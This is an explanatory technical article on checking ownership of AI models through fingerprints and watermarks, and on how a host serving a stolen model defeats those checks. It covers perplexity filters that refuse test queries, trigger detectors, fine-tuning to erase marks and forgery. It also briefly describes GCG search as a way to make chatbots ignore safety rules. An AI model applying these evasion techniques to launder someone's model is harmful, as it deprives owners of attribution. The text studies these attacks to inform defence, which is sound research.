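# How a dishonest host can defeat ownership checks on AI models: threat models and attacks

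## How an owner checks whether a served model is theirs

Model ownership verification tests whether an AI model run by one party is copied or derived from another party's model. A trained model is essentially a large file of numbers, called its weights. Training a model can be very expensive, but anyone who has the file can copy it for almost nothing, change it slightly and sell access to it under a new name. Some developers publish their weights under licences that require attribution or forbid commercial use, while others keep theirs private and worry about leaks. In either case, the owner, the party that trained the model, may come to suspect a service run by another party, the host, which controls the service's weights, inputs and outputs. Often the owner can only send questions to the service and read its answers.

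### Three models with an undeclared origin

Llama3-V, a Stanford team's model for images and text, was an unattributed derivative of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, from Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest. A user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, pzc163, first raised the matter in *llama3-V project is stealing a lot of academic work*, pointing to an identical structure and to code that differed mainly in formatting and variable names. MiniCPM's developers then found that Llama3-V's weights ran correctly on MiniCPM's code once the parameters were renamed. TechNode reported in *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024) that two members of the Stanford team apologised for plagiarism in June 2024 and promised to withdraw the model.

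They also compared the two models' behaviour. MiniCPM could read a rare script that scribes wrote on bamboo slips in China's Warring States period, because its developers had scanned and annotated images of such slips, which they had not released. On 1,000 of these images, Llama3-V and MiniCPM gave the same prediction 87% of the time, while the overlap between the other models tested was zero. Those models were also built on Llama 3, so a shared base could not explain the match. Llama3-V got 236 images wrong and MiniCPM 194, and 182 of the errors fell on the same images. If the errors had been unrelated, about 46 would have coincided. Some images are hard for any model, which would increase the overlap, but the unreleased images were the only known source of the skill.

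The second case was a leak. On or about 28 January 2024, an anonymous user posted the language model miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face. People noticed that its prompt format matched that of the French company Mistral and that it scored close to the best model of the day. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked "a quantised (and watermarked) version of an old model", according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model nearing GPT-4*. Quantising a model means storing its weights with fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Mistral had itself made the model by retraining Meta's Llama 2.

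A company may hide a model's origin even when it has permission to use the model. In March 2026 Cursor, which sells a coding tool, launched Composer 2 without mentioning that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* recounts how a developer routed the tool's traffic through a proxy and found Kimi's name in the model identifier. Cursor admitted the omission, and Moonshot confirmed that Cursor had used the model under a commercial arrangement. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how it continued Kimi's training on mostly code. Cursor says only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi base, so ownership here is partly a matter of degree.

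Luck helped in all three cases. The Llama3-V and miqu files were public, and Cursor had left a name in its traffic that its previous product would have hidden. If a host publishes no files and renames its model, the owner has only the model's answers as evidence.

### From a prompt to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token of the prompt into a list of numbers, passes these lists through a stack of layers and arrives at a list h, the hidden state, which represents the context so far. A final step multiplies h by a matrix W and adds a vector b. The result z contains one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, as Xu, Yue and colleagues set out in *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025):

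z = Wh + b, and P(next token is v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With a toy vocabulary of three tokens and scores of 5, 3 and 0, the probabilities come to about 88%, 12% and 0.6%. The software around the model then picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, while sampling draws at random according to the probabilities. The software appends the chosen token to the context and the calculation starts again.

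Two models with different weights will assign somewhat different probabilities to tokens, and an owner hopes to recognise those differences. But the owner, like any customer of the service, sees only the chosen tokens. The probabilities stay on the host's machine, where the host's software chooses the tokens.

### Fingerprints, watermarks and access

A fingerprint is any feature by which a verifier can recognise a model. An intrinsic fingerprint exists without anyone altering the model to carry it. MiniCPM's skill at reading bamboo slips served as one, although its developers had not planned this. More commonly, the owner finds intrinsic fingerprints by searching for strange strings of text to which only their model gives a particular reply. The owner trains or edits an embedded fingerprint into the weights, usually as a set of secret queries with fixed responses.

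An output watermark is a secret statistical pattern in the text that a model generates. The generating software slightly favours certain tokens, and a detector uses the secret to count how often they occur. These watermarks are normally used to trace text, but some researchers train such a pattern into the weights and use it to recognise the model.

Papers use "watermark" and "fingerprint" inconsistently. Some use "fingerprint" for what others call a model watermark, though researchers once reserved it for features that nobody had inserted. *Identifying Appropriate Intellectual Property Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (Lederer, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) uses it for a mark that differs for each recipient, so that the owner can find out who leaked a copy. Xu and colleagues use "fingerprint" for both intrinsic and embedded features and treat marks on text separately. Their usage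 is the most convenient for ownership checks because, with either kind of feature, the verifier checks whether the suspect model has it.

The verifier's access matters as much as the type of mark. A verifier with white-box access can inspect the weights and internal activations, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* (2026) used a white-box method to compare weights and a black-box method to compare behaviour in Nvidia's Nemotron and Alibaba's Qwen models, which are publicly documented as related. The host has white-box access, but the owner rarely gets the weights from an uncooperative host. Lederer and colleagues say this is why black-box methods are more popular.

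### One check, step by step

The current form of the black-box check comes from work on image classifiers. In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) collected 100 abstract images, called the trigger set, and gave each one a random class, such as "automobile". They then trained a classifier on ordinary photographs and the trigger set together, adding two trigger images to every batch. A large network has enough spare capacity to memorise a hundred arbitrary labels without losing accuracy on ordinary photographs.

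The owner also publishes a commitment, a timestamped cryptographic record that fixes the images and labels without revealing them. To check an ownership claim, the verifier first confirms that the labels are wrong, since any competent classifier would reproduce correct ones. The verifier then checks the images and labels against the commitment to make sure that the owner did not invent them after seeing the suspect model. Finally, the verifier runs the images through the suspect model and accepts the claim if the model returns the assigned label for all but a small share ε of them.

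In the experiments, the marked models returned the assigned label for all 100 images. An unmarked model did so for 7% of the images on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and for 1% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. The check works because these rates are close to chance and far below the marked models' 100%.

A check on a language model works the same way, with text in place of pictures. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) examines Instructional Fingerprints, among other schemes. In this scheme, the owner sends the service a verification query containing a request to decrypt a certain message and a hint that this is a fingerprint message. The owner then compares the reply with the expected response, a fixed sentence ending in a secret word.

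Comparing text is harder than comparing class labels, because a reply can be nearly right. Nasery and colleagues distinguish three matching rules. The strictest requires the reply to begin with the exact expected response, ignoring spacing. A looser rule accepts the response anywhere in the reply, and the loosest looks only for a keyword, here the secret word. A looser rule is harder for a host to evade, but an unrelated model is also more likely to match it by accident.

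### How many matches are enough

One match proves little, so the owner needs a decision threshold: the number of matches at which a suspicion becomes a claim. Let p be the probability that an independent model, one with no descent from the owner's, matches a given query. If the queries are independent of one another, the number of accidental matches among 16 queries follows the binomial distribution, and

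P(at least k matches) = Σ C(16, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(16 − j), summed over j from k to 16,

where C(16, j) counts the ways to choose j queries out of 16. For p = 0.01 and k = 5 the first term is 4,368 × 0.01⁵ × 0.99¹¹, or about 3.9 in 10 million. The remaining terms bring the total to 4.0 in 10 million. The table repeats the sum for other thresholds, and for p = 0.07, the rate at which the unmarked ten-class model matched its triggers. Its last column assumes that the owner's model would match all 16 queries if the host did not interfere.

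| Matches required out of 16 | Chance of a false accusation, p = 0.01 | Chance of a false accusation, p = 0.07 | Matches the host must prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 69% | 16 |
| 2 | 1.1% | 31% | 15 |
| 3 | 0.05% | 10% | 14 |
| 4 | 0.0017% | 2.2% | 13 |
| 5 | 0.00004% | 0.4% | 12 |

Suppose an owner checks sixteen answers from each service, and an unrelated model has only a p = 0.01 chance of matching each one. An owner who screens a thousand unrelated services and accuses any host with at least two matches should still expect to accuse about eleven innocent hosts. Requiring five matches lowers that number to almost zero, but it also lets a dishonest host escape by spoiling twelve answers instead of fifteen.

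All of this depends on p, which the owner has to estimate from models known to be unrelated. When p rises from 0.01 to 0.07, the risk at five matches grows nearly ten-thousandfold. Test conditions can also shift the rate. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) studied a related problem, how to check whether a reseller serves the model its customer pays for. Tests calibrated on fresh conversations wrongly flagged honest models in long conversations, in the worst case every time. Drawing the reference answers from the claimed model on the same conversation history reduced the false alarm rate on two closed models to 5.6%.

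The queries can also fail to be independent. Suppose all 16 share one template and an unrelated model happens to respond to it. In the extreme case, the 16 queries amount to one, and the chance of five or more matches rises from 4 in 10 million to 1%. Random choice is the usual protection. Adi and colleagues drew their images and labels at random partly so that one trigger would reveal nothing about the others.

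In January 2026 the head of one South Korean start-up claimed that Solar Open 100B, a model from another South Korean company, Upstage, was derived from the Chinese model GLM-4.5-Air. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reported that he had found 96.8% similarity in certain parameters. That figure means little unless one knows how similar those parameters are in unrelated models. The dispute ended within days with a public apology and a technical verification, according to Yoo (2026), in *South Korea's AI-model plagiarism spat ends fast, leaving hard questions*. In July 2025 an entity called HonestAGI reported an "extraordinary correlation" between Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B, and Huawei's laboratory replied that it had not trained its model on top of anyone else's, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models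 copied Alibaba's* (2025).

### Five criteria, and the difference an opponent makes

Researchers usually judge a fingerprint by five criteria, and the trigger set can illustrate each of them.

- Harmlessness: the fingerprint should not make the model worse. The marked ten-class models scored 93.7% and 93.8% on ordinary test images, against 93.4% without the mark.
- Effectiveness: the check should succeed on a model that carries the fingerprint, as it did on all 100 triggers.
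- Reliability: unrelated models should not pass. This is where p and the threshold come in.
- Robustness: the fingerprint should survive changes to the weights, to the way a query reaches the model and to the way the software picks its output.
- Stealthiness: a host should not be able to pick out the verification queries. Here the trigger set looks weak, since an abstract image stands out among photographs of cars and frogs.

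Adi and colleagues tested robustness by fine-tuning the marked model, which means training it further. They let the attacker use as many examples and passes over the data as the original training had used. In two of the four variants they tested, the attacker also replaced the output layer with random numbers before retraining. Models that had learned the trigger set from the start kept it in all four variants. A model that had learned it only after its normal training lost much of it on the hundred-class task when the attacker reset the output layer and retrained all the layers. Under their working definition, a changed model had to remain accurate on both the ordinary test images and the triggers to still count as the owner's.

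These tests were demanding, but they covered only one kind of change. Fine-tuning on ordinary data is meant to improve performance on that data. It doesn't specifically target a hundred unusual things the model has memorized, so they may well survive. A dishonest host wants the check to fail while customers stay satisfied. It may not have to change the weights at all, because it also controls what goes into the model and what comes out.

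Nasery and colleagues found that earlier evaluations had mostly covered incremental fine-tuning, merging with other models and changes of prompt. They designed attacks on ten published fingerprinting schemes and measured the attack success rate, which is the share of verification queries that no longer reveal the fingerprint. It reached 100% for eight of the schemes, 94% for another and 65% for the last. Even a 94% success rate leaves the owner with weak evidence, because only about one query in sixteen still matches, and an unrelated model with a p = 0.01 chance of matching each query would produce at least one match in sixteen queries 15% of the time. Customers might not notice much difference in the attacked model. The best attacks on Instructional Fingerprints suppressed every fingerprint response, even under the loose keyword rule, while the model lost less than 5% of its benchmark accuracy.

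## What the dishonest host is assumed to have, know and want

The success rates that Nasery and colleagues measured depend on what they allowed the host to do. A host that had the owner's list of secret queries could simply refuse to answer them, while one that had never heard of fingerprinting would have no reason to try. Security researchers therefore start from a threat model, a description of what the attacker has, knows and wants. In this one, the host has the weights of a fingerprinted model and serves it through an API, an interface that lets customers' software send queries and receive answers. The owner can reach the suspect model only through the same API. Four premises fill in the rest:

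- The host knows the fingerprinting method and can use it to make fingerprints of its own.
- The host does not know the owner's random choices, such as which questions and answers make up the fingerprint.
- The host cannot run a different language model of the same quality.
- The host can inspect the weights, run the model as often as it likes and change it offline.

The host wants to give customers useful answers while the owner's check fails. The attack success rate measures how many verification queries fail, and normalized utility measures how useful the answers remain:

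normalized utility = average benchmark accuracy under attack / average benchmark accuracy without it

The four benchmarks test instruction following, school mathematics, graduate-level science and trivia. Nasery and colleagues measured utility on models without a fingerprint, so that any utility lost to the fingerprint would not be attributed to the attack.

Normalized utility is an average over four benchmarks, so it can hide a large loss on one of them. If a model is equally accurate on all four and an attack lowers its accuracy on trivia alone by a fifth, its normalized utility is still 95%. Trivia was the benchmark most sensitive to how much of the reply the attack altered, because its questions call for short factual answers. A host whose customers mostly look up facts would therefore lose more utility than the average indicates.

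### Why the host knows the method

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Cryptographers call this Kerckhoffs's principle. A leaked key is easy to replace, but a method that many people use is hard to keep secret and hard to change. For a fingerprint, the method is the recipe for making queries and responses, and the key is the set of random choices the owner made while following it.

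Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, also assume that the attacker fully understands the algorithm and the verification procedure. They require the owner to prove ownership by a procedure that outsiders can reproduce, which would be impossible if the method were secret.

Under this principle, it matters which parts of a fingerprint are random. In Instructional Fingerprints, the owner chooses the message to decrypt, but the hint about fingerprints is the same in every query, so the host knows it. In *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, Fu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried an existing attack that exploits such telltale words. It suppressed every Instructional Fingerprint but had no effect on two schemes whose queries lack such words.

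### What the host gains by knowing more

*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) varies the attacker's knowledge while keeping the fingerprint the same. Its scheme, LLMPrint, uses 300 pairs of words, such as two animals or two colours. For each pair, the owner searches for a string of text that makes their model slightly more likely to begin its reply with one word than with the other. These 300 preferences form the fingerprint. The verifier counts how many of them the suspect model shares and compares that number with the agreement found in 13 unrelated models.

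Three attackers then tried to disguise models derived from Llama-3-8B, all of which the check had recognised beforehand.

| Attacker | What it knows | What it does | Models still recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | The owner's prompts, word pairs and search settings | Fine-tunes the model to reverse the preferences | 0% |
| Grey-box | The method, the search settings and the fixed opening of every prompt, but not the word pairs | Makes 300 prompts from random word pairs of its own | 16.7% |
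| Black-box | The general idea | Does the same with a similar opening and its own settings | 96.7% |

The labels here describe the attacker's knowledge. Hu and colleagues also use "grey-box" and "black-box" to describe the verifier's access, where a grey-box verifier can see token probabilities as well as the text.

Hu and colleagues take the results as evidence of strong robustness and say that the grey-box attacker knows more than a real one would. But of the three attackers, this one is closest to the host in Nasery and colleagues' threat model, who knows everything about the method except the random choices. Hu and colleagues have also published the fixed opening, the search settings and the code. By Kerckhoffs's principle, LLMPrint should therefore be judged by the 16.7% figure.

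The secret word pair also comes from a rather small set. The paper lists 20 categories of 20 words each, and the owner draws both words from one category, which allows at most 20 × 190 = 3,800 pairs. At the reported 0.2 hours of graphics-processor time per prompt, a host could practise on every possible pair in about 760 hours of processor time. An owner could make this harder by choosing other words. Hu and colleagues report how often the check recognised the attacked models but not how well those models performed, so it's unclear whether they were still worth serving.

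### When the secret queries leak

The white-box attacker needs the owner's secret queries to leak, and an ordinary ownership check can leak them. To test a service, the owner has to send the queries to the host's computers, where the host can record them. The host may not be able to pick them out from millions of others at first, but a public dispute reveals them. Under Russinovich and colleagues' procedure, the claimant presents the full set of questions, the set of possible responses and the function that links them. Anyone who serves a copy of the model can then block those questions.

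The obvious remedy is to keep some queries in reserve. *AttnDiff* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this for a fingerprint that requires access to the model's internals. The method changes one word in a sentence, for example from "parallel lines never intersect" to "parallel lines always intersect", and records the shift in the model's attention, meaning how strongly it draws on each earlier word. Comparing these shifts in two models across 60 pairs of sentences gives a similarity score of up to 1.

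Before the attack, the suspect's similarity score was 0.992. The attacker obtained 12 of the 60 pairs and trained the suspect to suppress the shifts they caused. Similarity fell to 0.738 on the leaked pairs but stayed at 0.991 on 60 new pairs. With 48 leaked pairs, similarity on those pairs fell only to 0.917, perhaps because the attacker had to spread the same 96 training steps over more pairs.

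Whether 0.738 would let the host escape depends on the decision threshold. In a separate test on 36 derived and 33 unrelated models, a threshold of 0.90 produced no false accusations. The attacked model would fall below that threshold and escape. A threshold of 0.25 caught every derived model but also flagged eight unrelated ones.

Fresh queries protect the owner only if the host's training does not carry over to them. It barely carried over in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, which covered one pair of models and a short training run. In the LLMPrint test it carried over very well. The grey-box attacker had never seen the owner's prompts, but it hid five models in six by training against prompts of its own. An owner who plans to rely on queries held in reserve would have to test them against a host that trains on imitations of them.

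### Whether the host has another model as good

A host with a second model of equal quality could use it to reword every answer, which would remove any exact phrase the owner was looking for. Nasery and colleagues rule this out, arguing that such a host would have no reason to steal the first model. They offer no data to support this argument, and how well it holds depends on the kind of model.

The assumption that the host has no good substitute is most plausible for a leaked private model that outperforms everything available for download. As long as that lead lasts, rewording the model's answers with an open model would probably make them worse. But the lead shrinks whenever a developer releases a better open model, so a host that has no good substitute in the month of the leak may have one a year later, when the owner may still be gathering evidence.

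The premise is much weaker for a model whose owner has published the weights under a restrictive licence, because other developers publish models of similar size and quality, and the host can download several. The host may still prefer a particular model for a rare skill, such as MiniCPM's ability to read bamboo slips. Switching models may not let the host avoid fingerprints, since the alternatives can have their own. Fu and colleagues, for example, assume a host that has several models, all fingerprinted, and combines their answers.

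Nasery and colleagues' experiments don't satisfy the premise that the host lacks access to an equally good model. They used Llama and Qwen models with about 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and better models than the smallest of these are freely available. This does not undermine their results, because none of their attacks relied on an equally good model. A host that had one could use the same attacks and also use that model to reword its answers, so the premise makes the host weaker than many real hosts would be.

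It also leaves the host free to use weaker models. One attack uses GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to screen incoming queries. A host that can recognise suspicious queries could send only those to a weaker model, and most customers would never notice. The lack of an equal substitute therefore matters mainly for attacks that alter every answer.

### How much quality a host would give up

Researchers have mostly settled by convention how much accuracy a dishonest host would give up. *SoK* (Lukas, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) tested attacks on eleven schemes for marking image classifiers, and counted an attack as successful only if the classifier lost no more than five percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in a thousand classes, that limit would allow a drop from about 75.5% to 70.5%. On the easier CIFAR-10, it would allow a drop from 94.2% to 89.2%, which would nearly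 double the number of mistakes, and customers would probably notice. The best attacks on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy by less than one point, so they would also have met a much stricter limit.

The best model that the host could serve without fear of an ownership claim sets a more natural limit on how much quality it will give up. Suppose the stolen model scores 80 on the tasks customers care about and the best lawful alternative scores 76. An attack that pushes normalized utility below 76/80, or 95%, leaves the host worse off than if it had switched models. If the best alternative scores only 60, the host can lose up to a quarter of the stolen model's accuracy before it would do better to switch. Legal risk would make a host switch sooner, and the cost of moving to another model would make it hold out longer. By this reasoning, the further a stolen model is ahead of the lawful alternatives,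 the more quality its host can give up, so a 5% bound understates the loss that the host of an exceptional model would tolerate.

General benchmarks may also be the wrong measure of a model's value to a host. Hu and colleagues tested LLMPrint on 103 models that other people had made by further training Mistral-7B, chosen by number of downloads. With access to token probabilities, it failed to identify ten of them as derived from Mistral-7B. Those ten scored, on average, nearly 20 percentage points below the original on the benchmark where each had lost the most. Nobody is known to have altered them to evade a check, and some may have been specialised for other work, but people downloaded them despite the losses. A host with a narrow market could accept a large loss on school mathematics if its customers don't use the model for that.

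### How other researchers describe the host

A fingerprint can look robust in one paper and weak in another because the papers assume different threat models. *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes TOPF, the newest method compared here. The owner collects the suspect model's answers and calculates how probable each token would have been under the owner's model and under several public reference models. If the answers fit the owner's model unusually well, the suspect model is probably derived from it.

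| Threat model | Host's access | Host's knowledge | Host's resources | Host's goal | Verifier's access to the suspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasery and colleagues | Weights, inputs and outputs | The method, but not the owner's random choices | No other model of equal quality | Useful answers and failed verification | API only |
| Lukas and colleagues | Weights, or only an API for some attacks | The scheme and the model's architecture, but not the scheme's settings | Unlimited computing, and labels for at most a third of the data | A mark below the threshold, with at most five points of accuracy lost | Weights or API, depending on the scheme |
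| Fu and colleagues | Several models it obtained without permission | Nothing about the queries or how the owner chose them | Several models, all fingerprinted | Every check fails, and the group performs at least as well as its best member | API only |
| Zhang and colleagues | Weights | In one test, the procedure and 20–80% of a pool of test sentences | Any change to the weights or architecture, with 96 training steps in that test | No attribution, while the model stays useful | Weights and internal activations |
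| Yang and colleagues | The stolen model | Nothing about the owner's "secret verification mechanisms" | Any later change to the model or its deployment | Keep the model's abilities and claim to have made it independently | API only |

Yang and colleagues allow their host to change the model or its deployment in any way, but their experiments cover common changes such as new system prompts, retrieval of documents, paraphrased inputs, fine-tuning, merging and quantization. They leave attacks designed specifically against TOPF to future work. It's also unclear what they assume the host doesn't know. The method can hardly be the secret, since the code is public and the questions come from public collections. The secret might be the choice of questions or the trained component that compares the probabilities. TOPF's accuracy therefore can't be compared directly with the figures that Nasery and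 colleagues obtained with attacks tailored to each scheme.

The verifier's access matters just as much. Zhang and colleagues consider a model that someone has released or an authority has seized. A host that only filters queries or edits answers gains nothing against a verifier who reads the weights, provided those are the weights the host actually serves.

Russinovich and colleagues also assume that the attacker may have several copies of a model with different fingerprints and can compare them, a power the table leaves out. If an owner marks each customer's copy differently to trace leaks, two customers who cooperate can make this comparison.

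### Evasion, removal and forgery

A host can defeat an owner in three ways. In evasion, the host leaves the fingerprint in the weights but prevents the owner from detecting it, for example by blocking a query or changing a reply. In removal, the host alters the weights until the fingerprint is gone. In forgery, the host produces its own evidence, either to support a rival claim to the model or to pass one model off as another. Papers don't always distinguish these. Lukas and colleagues use "removal attack" for anything that makes the check fail, including blurring an image before it reaches the classifier, which doesn't change the weights.

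Evasion often takes less effort than removal, and the host can turn it on and off. But it works only while the host controls access to the model. If a court orders an inspection of the weights, or somebody leaks the host's copy, the owner can still find the fingerprint. Removing the fingerprint would protect the host in both cases, though retraining can damage the model.

A host with enough data and computing power could also train a model from scratch, which would have no fingerprint to remove. Any proof that a fingerprint is unremovable must therefore assume that the host's resources are limited. Lukas and colleagues assume limited labelled data, because a host with plenty of it would not need to steal a model.

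With either approach, the host can't easily tell whether it has succeeded, because it does not have the secret queries. But since the method is public, the host can practise by putting its own fingerprints into a copy of the model, attacking them and measuring the result. This is a large part of what the host gains from knowing the method.

Forgery can work even when the owner's fingerprint is intact. Russinovich and colleagues describe a case in which one party publishes a model, a second fine-tunes it and adds a fingerprint, and a third fine-tunes the second party's version. Both earlier parties can then show a fingerprint in the final model. The first party shows that its fingerprint came earlier by finding it in the second party's version too.

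### The attack as a game

For evasion and removal, the contest can be written as a game between the owner and the host:

1. The owner makes random choices K and obtains a fingerprinted model M, with n secret queries and a threshold of t matches.
2. The host receives M and the method, but not K. Within its resources, it builds a service S.
3. The owner sends the n queries to S and counts the matches, X.
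4. The host wins if X < t and U(S) / U(M) ≥ 1 − δ, where U measures usefulness and δ is the largest loss the host will accept.

Both winning conditions are necessary. Without the limit on quality, the host could win by returning random words. The owner's threshold needs a limit too, because an owner who set t to zero would win every game but also accuse every innocent service.

Lukas and colleagues deal with innocent models by adding a coin toss. The owner receives either the attacked copy or an unmarked model, each with probability one half, and has to say which it is. If the test recognises attacked copies at rate d and wrongly flags unmarked models at rate f, then

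P(the owner is right) = ½d + ½(1 − f).

The host wins if the owner's chance of being right is at most a tiny amount above one half, the rate for guessing. In the Llama-3-8B tests, LLMPrint's check flagged none of the unrelated models, so f is about 0. Against the black-box attacker, d is 0.967, so the formula gives the owner a 98% chance of being right. Against the grey-box attacker, d is 0.167 and the chance is only 58%. That is still slightly better than guessing, but it would be of little use in a dispute over a single service.

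### From spoiled answers to a failed claim

An attack's success rate measures the share of queries it spoils, but the host wins only if the total number of matches stays below the threshold. An attack with a high success rate can therefore still fail. In one of Nasery and colleagues' experiments, the owner had put 128 fingerprints into a model with Chain & Hash, the scheme of Russinovich and colleagues. The attack spoiled 95% of the answers and reduced utility by less than 6%, but about six queries still matched (5% of 128 is 6.4).

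Russinovich and colleagues found that unmarked models give a fingerprint response by accident less than one time in a thousand. If p = 0.001 and queries are independent, the binomial probability that an unrelated model produces six or more matches is about 4.9 in a billion. Six matches would therefore be very strong evidence for the owner, even though the attack had succeeded 95% of the time.

The same attack is much more effective when the owner sends fewer queries. Russinovich and colleagues' rule requires only two matches out of ten queries, which gives a false accusation rate of about 4.5 in 100,000. The table shows what happens when the owner sends more queries and sets the lowest threshold that keeps false accusations below 5 in 100,000. It assumes that each query independently has a 5% chance of escaping the attack.

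| Queries sent | Matches required | False accusations per 100,000 unrelated models | Chance that the host escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 4.5 | 91% |
| 32 | 3 | 0.5 | 79% |
| 64 | 3 | 4.0 | 37% |
| 128 | 4 | 1.0 | 11% |

The host would have to spoil at least 125 answers (97.7%) to be certain of escaping a check with 128 queries and a threshold of four, and nine to be certain of escaping a ten-query check. An owner with many fingerprints can therefore withstand an attack that would defeat a small set, if the host's prices and rate limits allow enough queries.

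The calculation may favor the owner more than a real dispute would, because its two rates come from different matching rules. The accidental match rate of one in a thousand assumes that the reply must begin with the expected response, while the 95% attack success rate comes from a looser rule that accepts the response anywhere in the reply. One of the Chain & Hash responses that Nasery and colleagues print is the word "Every", which an unrelated model could easily use somewhere in a sentence. If the looser rule raised p to 0.01, the chance of six accidental matches would rise from about 5 in a billion to about 1 in 500. An owner who loosens the matching rule to catch an evasive host has to measure p again under the new rule.

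## Recognising the owner's test queries

A host can prevent a match by using software that recognises the owner's verification queries before the model answers them. The software can then refuse to answer, answer at random or pass the queries to another model. Customers notice nothing unless the software mistakes their queries for tests, so the attack depends on how different the owner's queries look from theirs.

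### Detectors for image classifiers

Hitaj and Mancini (2018), in *Have You Stolen My Model?*, trained a detector to pick out the abstract images that Adi and colleagues used as triggers. They removed the output layer from an image classifier that stood in for the stolen model, so that it returned a list of visual features instead of a class. They passed equal numbers of photographs and abstract images through it and trained a small network to tell the two sets of features apart. Each pass over the data took under two seconds on an ordinary laptop, because the classifier had already learned the useful features.

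Detectors built on five well-known classifiers were 93–96% accurate. For a flagged image, the service would return a random class, because Hitaj and Mancini thought refusing to answer might make the owner suspicious. If the model has l classes, a random answer matches the owner's label with probability 1/l.

Hitaj and Mancini conclude that the few triggers that slip past the detector would raise no alarm. That is true if the owner expects nearly every trigger to match, but not if the owner compares the number of matches with chance. Suppose the detector misses 7 of 100 triggers and the model has a thousand classes. An unrelated model that guesses at random would match seven or more triggers about 1.5 times in 100 billion. With only ten classes, random answers to the other 93 triggers would add about nine matches, and an unrelated model would match the resulting total of 16 or more about 4%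 of the time. Random answers therefore hide a theft much better when the model has few classes.

This detector learned from examples of abstract images, so the host had to guess what the triggers looked like. Lee, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks*, trained theirs on ordinary images alone. They used autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. An autoencoder is worse at reconstructing kinds of images it wasn't trained on, so a poor reconstruction marks an image as a possible trigger. The researchers tested eleven marking schemes on five image collections, which gave 55 classifiers. Detection was at least 85% accurate for 38 of the 55, on equal numbers of trigger and ordinary images, where guessing would be right half the time.

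Accuracy on such a balanced test depends on both the share c of triggers that the detector catches and the share f of ordinary images that it wrongly flags. The accuracy is a = (c + 1 − f)/2, so c = 2a − 1 + f. Lee and colleagues set their thresholds to flag at most 0.1% of the images they had used for training. If that rate held for new images, a detector with 85% accuracy would catch about 70% of the triggers.

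The scheme that resisted detection best took its triggers from the same kind of images as the training data. Detection accuracy against it ranged from 55.5% to 85.5%, which by the same formula means catching between 11% and 71% of the triggers. Adi and colleagues' abstract images were harder to detect than one might expect, with an accuracy of 67.5% on CIFAR-10, or about 35% of the triggers caught. The original papers for only three of the eleven schemes had tested this kind of attack.

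### Why searched queries look like noise

Many intrinsic fingerprints for language models depend on queries as odd as an abstract picture among photographs. Their owners find these queries with greedy coordinate gradient search, or GCG, a method better known for finding strings that make chatbots ignore their safety rules. It works as follows:

1. The owner picks a response that the model would not normally give and starts from some string of tokens.
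2. The owner computes how the probability of that response would change if each token changed, which suggests promising replacements.
3. The owner tries a batch of these replacements, keeps the best one and repeats the process, often for hundreds of rounds.

The search optimises only the probability of the response, so the query can end up unreadable. Nasery and colleagues give an example that joins pieces of Russian, French, Chinese and English words.

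A small language model can measure this oddness. For a query of n tokens x₁, …, xₙ, the log-perplexity is

−(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the small model gives to each token after seeing the ones before it. Perplexity is the exponential of this number. If every token had a probability of one in a hundred, the perplexity would be 100 and the log-perplexity about 4.6. Ordinary text scores low because each word helps to predict the next, while token noise scores high.

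Perplexity also has a statistical justification. Suppose the host has to decide whether a query of n tokens came from the small language model or from someone drawing tokens uniformly at random from a vocabulary of size V. The logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second is n(log V − log-perplexity), so for queries of a given length, the best possible test is a threshold on perplexity. This result holds only approximately here, because real customers are not language models and GCG queries are not completely random. It does not guarantee that the threshold works well for queries written in fluent sentences.

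### How well the filter worked

Nasery and colleagues built this filter with two small models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. To choose a threshold, they measured the log-perplexity of queries from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. The service then refused any query above the threshold. They tried it on 128 fingerprints from each of three schemes:

- RoFL starts from random tokens, takes the model's own reply as the expected response and searches for a query that also produces it in models derived from the original.
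- ProFLingo puts a searched string of 32 tokens in front of a common-sense question, so that the model answers it wrongly, for example that the sun rises in the north.
- MergePrint searches for queries and then trains the responses into the weights, with the aim of surviving a merge with other models.

| Scheme | Attack success with GPT-2 as filter | Attack success with Llama-3.2-1B as filter | Loss of utility |
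|---|---|---|---|
| RoFL | Nearly 100% on a Llama model, about 90% on Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | None with the Llama filter, minimal with GPT-2 |
| ProFLingo | High | 100% | Minimal |
| MergePrint | High | 100% | None with the Llama filter |

At a 90% success rate, about 13 of the 128 queries would still match, far more than expected by chance. A host that used GPT-2 as the filter for its Qwen model could therefore lose the dispute, but the larger filter would leave the owner with no evidence.

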